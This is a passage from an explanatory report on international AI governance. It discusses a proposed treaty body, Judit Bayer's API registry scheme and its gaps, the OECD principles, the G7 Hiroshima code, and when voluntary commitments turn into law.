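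Its own proposal, a treaty-based organisation for civilian AI, goes well beyond China's. States would start with a framework convention and add protocols as they reached agreement. Specialist committees would write safety standards, and separate facilities would test frontier models and share computing power. A council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice.

Poorer countries would have a reason to join because they would gain access to shared technology. They would also have more influence than in a body run by the United States and China, since each state would have one vote in the main assembly. But the treaty would be slow, and military AI would need separate treaties. The US government, which objected to a panel that only writes reports, would be very unlikely to join a regulator that China had proposed. A cooperation body without the United States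 could still train inspectors and help countries buy chips, but it would have no influence over most of the leading developers.

### Bayer's registry

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, the Hungarian scholar Judit Bayer tries to avoid a treaty. She wants the EU to start a body concerned only with catastrophic risks, from AGI or from the misuse of other advanced systems. She leaves out privacy, bias and competition because governments will not agree on them. States, companies, researchers and civil society would share power, and a rapid-response unit could meet within hours of a warning.

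States could veto the basic standards but not enforcement decisions. This would prevent the deadlock in MIRI's draft treaty, where the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. It would also require both governments to let a body they didn't control act against their companies.

#### How it would work

Her method of enforcement relies on the application programming interface, or API. This is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Because the customer never receives the model, the developer can cut off access at any time. Bayer would give an international body similar power over developers:

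1. A developer registers every API that gives access to a high-risk model and accepts a short set of principles on transparency, harmful uses and risk.
2. The body certifies the API, which receives an internet address ending in ".aiapi".
3. Customers can see from the address that the API is certified, and automated tools can monitor it.
4. If the developer breaks the principles, the body removes the API from the registry, revokes access keys or puts the developer on a public list.

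The internet already has something similar. Only verified banks that meet security requirements can use addresses ending in ".bank". But most banks still use other addresses, and their customers don't seem to mind.

#### Where it fails

Removing an AI company's address would not switch off its model. The company could offer the same model at an ordinary address the next day, and the penalty would depend on how many customers left. Suppose a company earns €10 billion a year from its API and would gain €1 billion by releasing a model before the body approved it. Removal would deter the company only if it lost more than:

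€1 billion ÷ €10 billion = 10% of its API revenue

Companies that need the best model might well stay with an uncertified API. If the EU required businesses to use only certified APIs, many more would have to switch, which would give the registry real force. But the registry would then depend on a public law, which Bayer hoped to make unnecessary.

Private use is a bigger gap. A developer that runs a model only for its own engineers has no customers to lose and no public API to register. The registry would not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and it would not cover a secret government project. Bayer acknowledges that private systems could escape the scheme. She hopes public visibility will create a new standard, but that doesn't help with systems outsiders can't see.

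Openly released models also avoid the registry. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run a copy without asking for access. Bayer's argument depends on the premise that powerful models are increasingly hosted rather than downloaded, but the registry still can't control models already in circulation. A strict registry might even encourage some developers to publish their weights.

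Bayer also mentions unregistered or cloned APIs and the danger that large companies or powerful states could capture the body. She proposes rotating seats, appeals and published audits to reduce that danger. These rules are sensible, but an organisation that relies on voluntary membership risks losing companies if it offends them often.

The registry would work best against misuse by customers. If a criminal used a certified API to plan an attack, the registry could help other developers refuse the same customer. It would work less well for AGI, because the most dangerous period may come before the developer has any customers.

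### Whether promises become law

Supporters of voluntary commitments hope they will lead to laws, while critics worry that companies and governments will use them as an excuse to avoid laws. Two older sets of principles show that both can happen.

#### The OECD principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its principles on AI in May 2019. The principles call for AI that respects human rights and is transparent, robust and accountable. Forty-two countries, including the United States, endorsed them at the time. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on them.

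Some of the OECD's work became law. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use definitions very close to it. Shared wording makes it easier for companies to comply in several places and for governments to compare their rules.

But definitions create no duties by themselves. The EU turned general principles into legal requirements backed by fines and inspections because its legislature wanted to. The United States endorsed the same principles but, seven years later, still has no comparable federal law. The principles probably influenced how the EU wrote its law more than its decision to pass one.

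#### The Hiroshima process

The G7 began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code lists 11 actions, including assessing risks before release, reporting incidents and protecting models against theft. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow the code. It published the first 20 reports that April, almost 18 months after the code. Companies write their own reports, and no inspector checks them.

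The G7 code nearly helped to delay binding law in the EU. In November 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of detailed legal duties. They suggested basing the codes on the Hiroshima principles, with no sanctions at first. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties, and the final Act included them. Much of what the G7 had asked developers to do voluntarily, such as risk assessment, incident reporting and security, is now compulsory for the most capable models on the EU market.

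At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" to establish globally accepted standards for testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The G7's Hiroshima process had begun three years earlier, but he evidently did not think it filled that role.

#### What makes the difference

In the United States, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California made a voluntary commitment binding through legislation, which has lasted longer. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and since January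 2026 California law has required the largest developers to do so.

A public promise can also have legal effects without a new law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised safety tests it had never run could face enforcement. This risk gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

Voluntary commitments therefore seem to become law when a legislature already wants to act and can use their wording. When it doesn't want to act, the government can cite the commitments in place of legislation. On that basis, the Paris Call has a fair chance of influencing European law. The White House accord is more likely to replace legislation than to lead to it, at least under the present administration, although an auditor's findings could later be useful to Congress.

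### Voluntary arrangements and the six questions

1. The UN bodies and the four texts of 2026 bind nobody in law. Their promises and requests concern the governments and companies that took part.
2. Most of the promises concern testing before release and incidents afterwards. Internal controls could apply earlier, but each company decides how. Bayer's registry would apply only when a developer gave customers access.
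3. Signatories variously promise independent evaluation, incident alerts, ways to interrupt models, and oversight by boards and auditors. None of them promises to stop development at a particular level of capability.
4. Companies choose how much access evaluators and auditors get. The UN panel can assess published evidence but can't demand more.
5. A company that breaks a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps a consumer protection case. A government risks only criticism.
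6. The United States and China take part in their own dialogue, but neither signed the Finnish-led call or the Paris Call. Several leading American companies have signed the Paris Call or the White House accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both.
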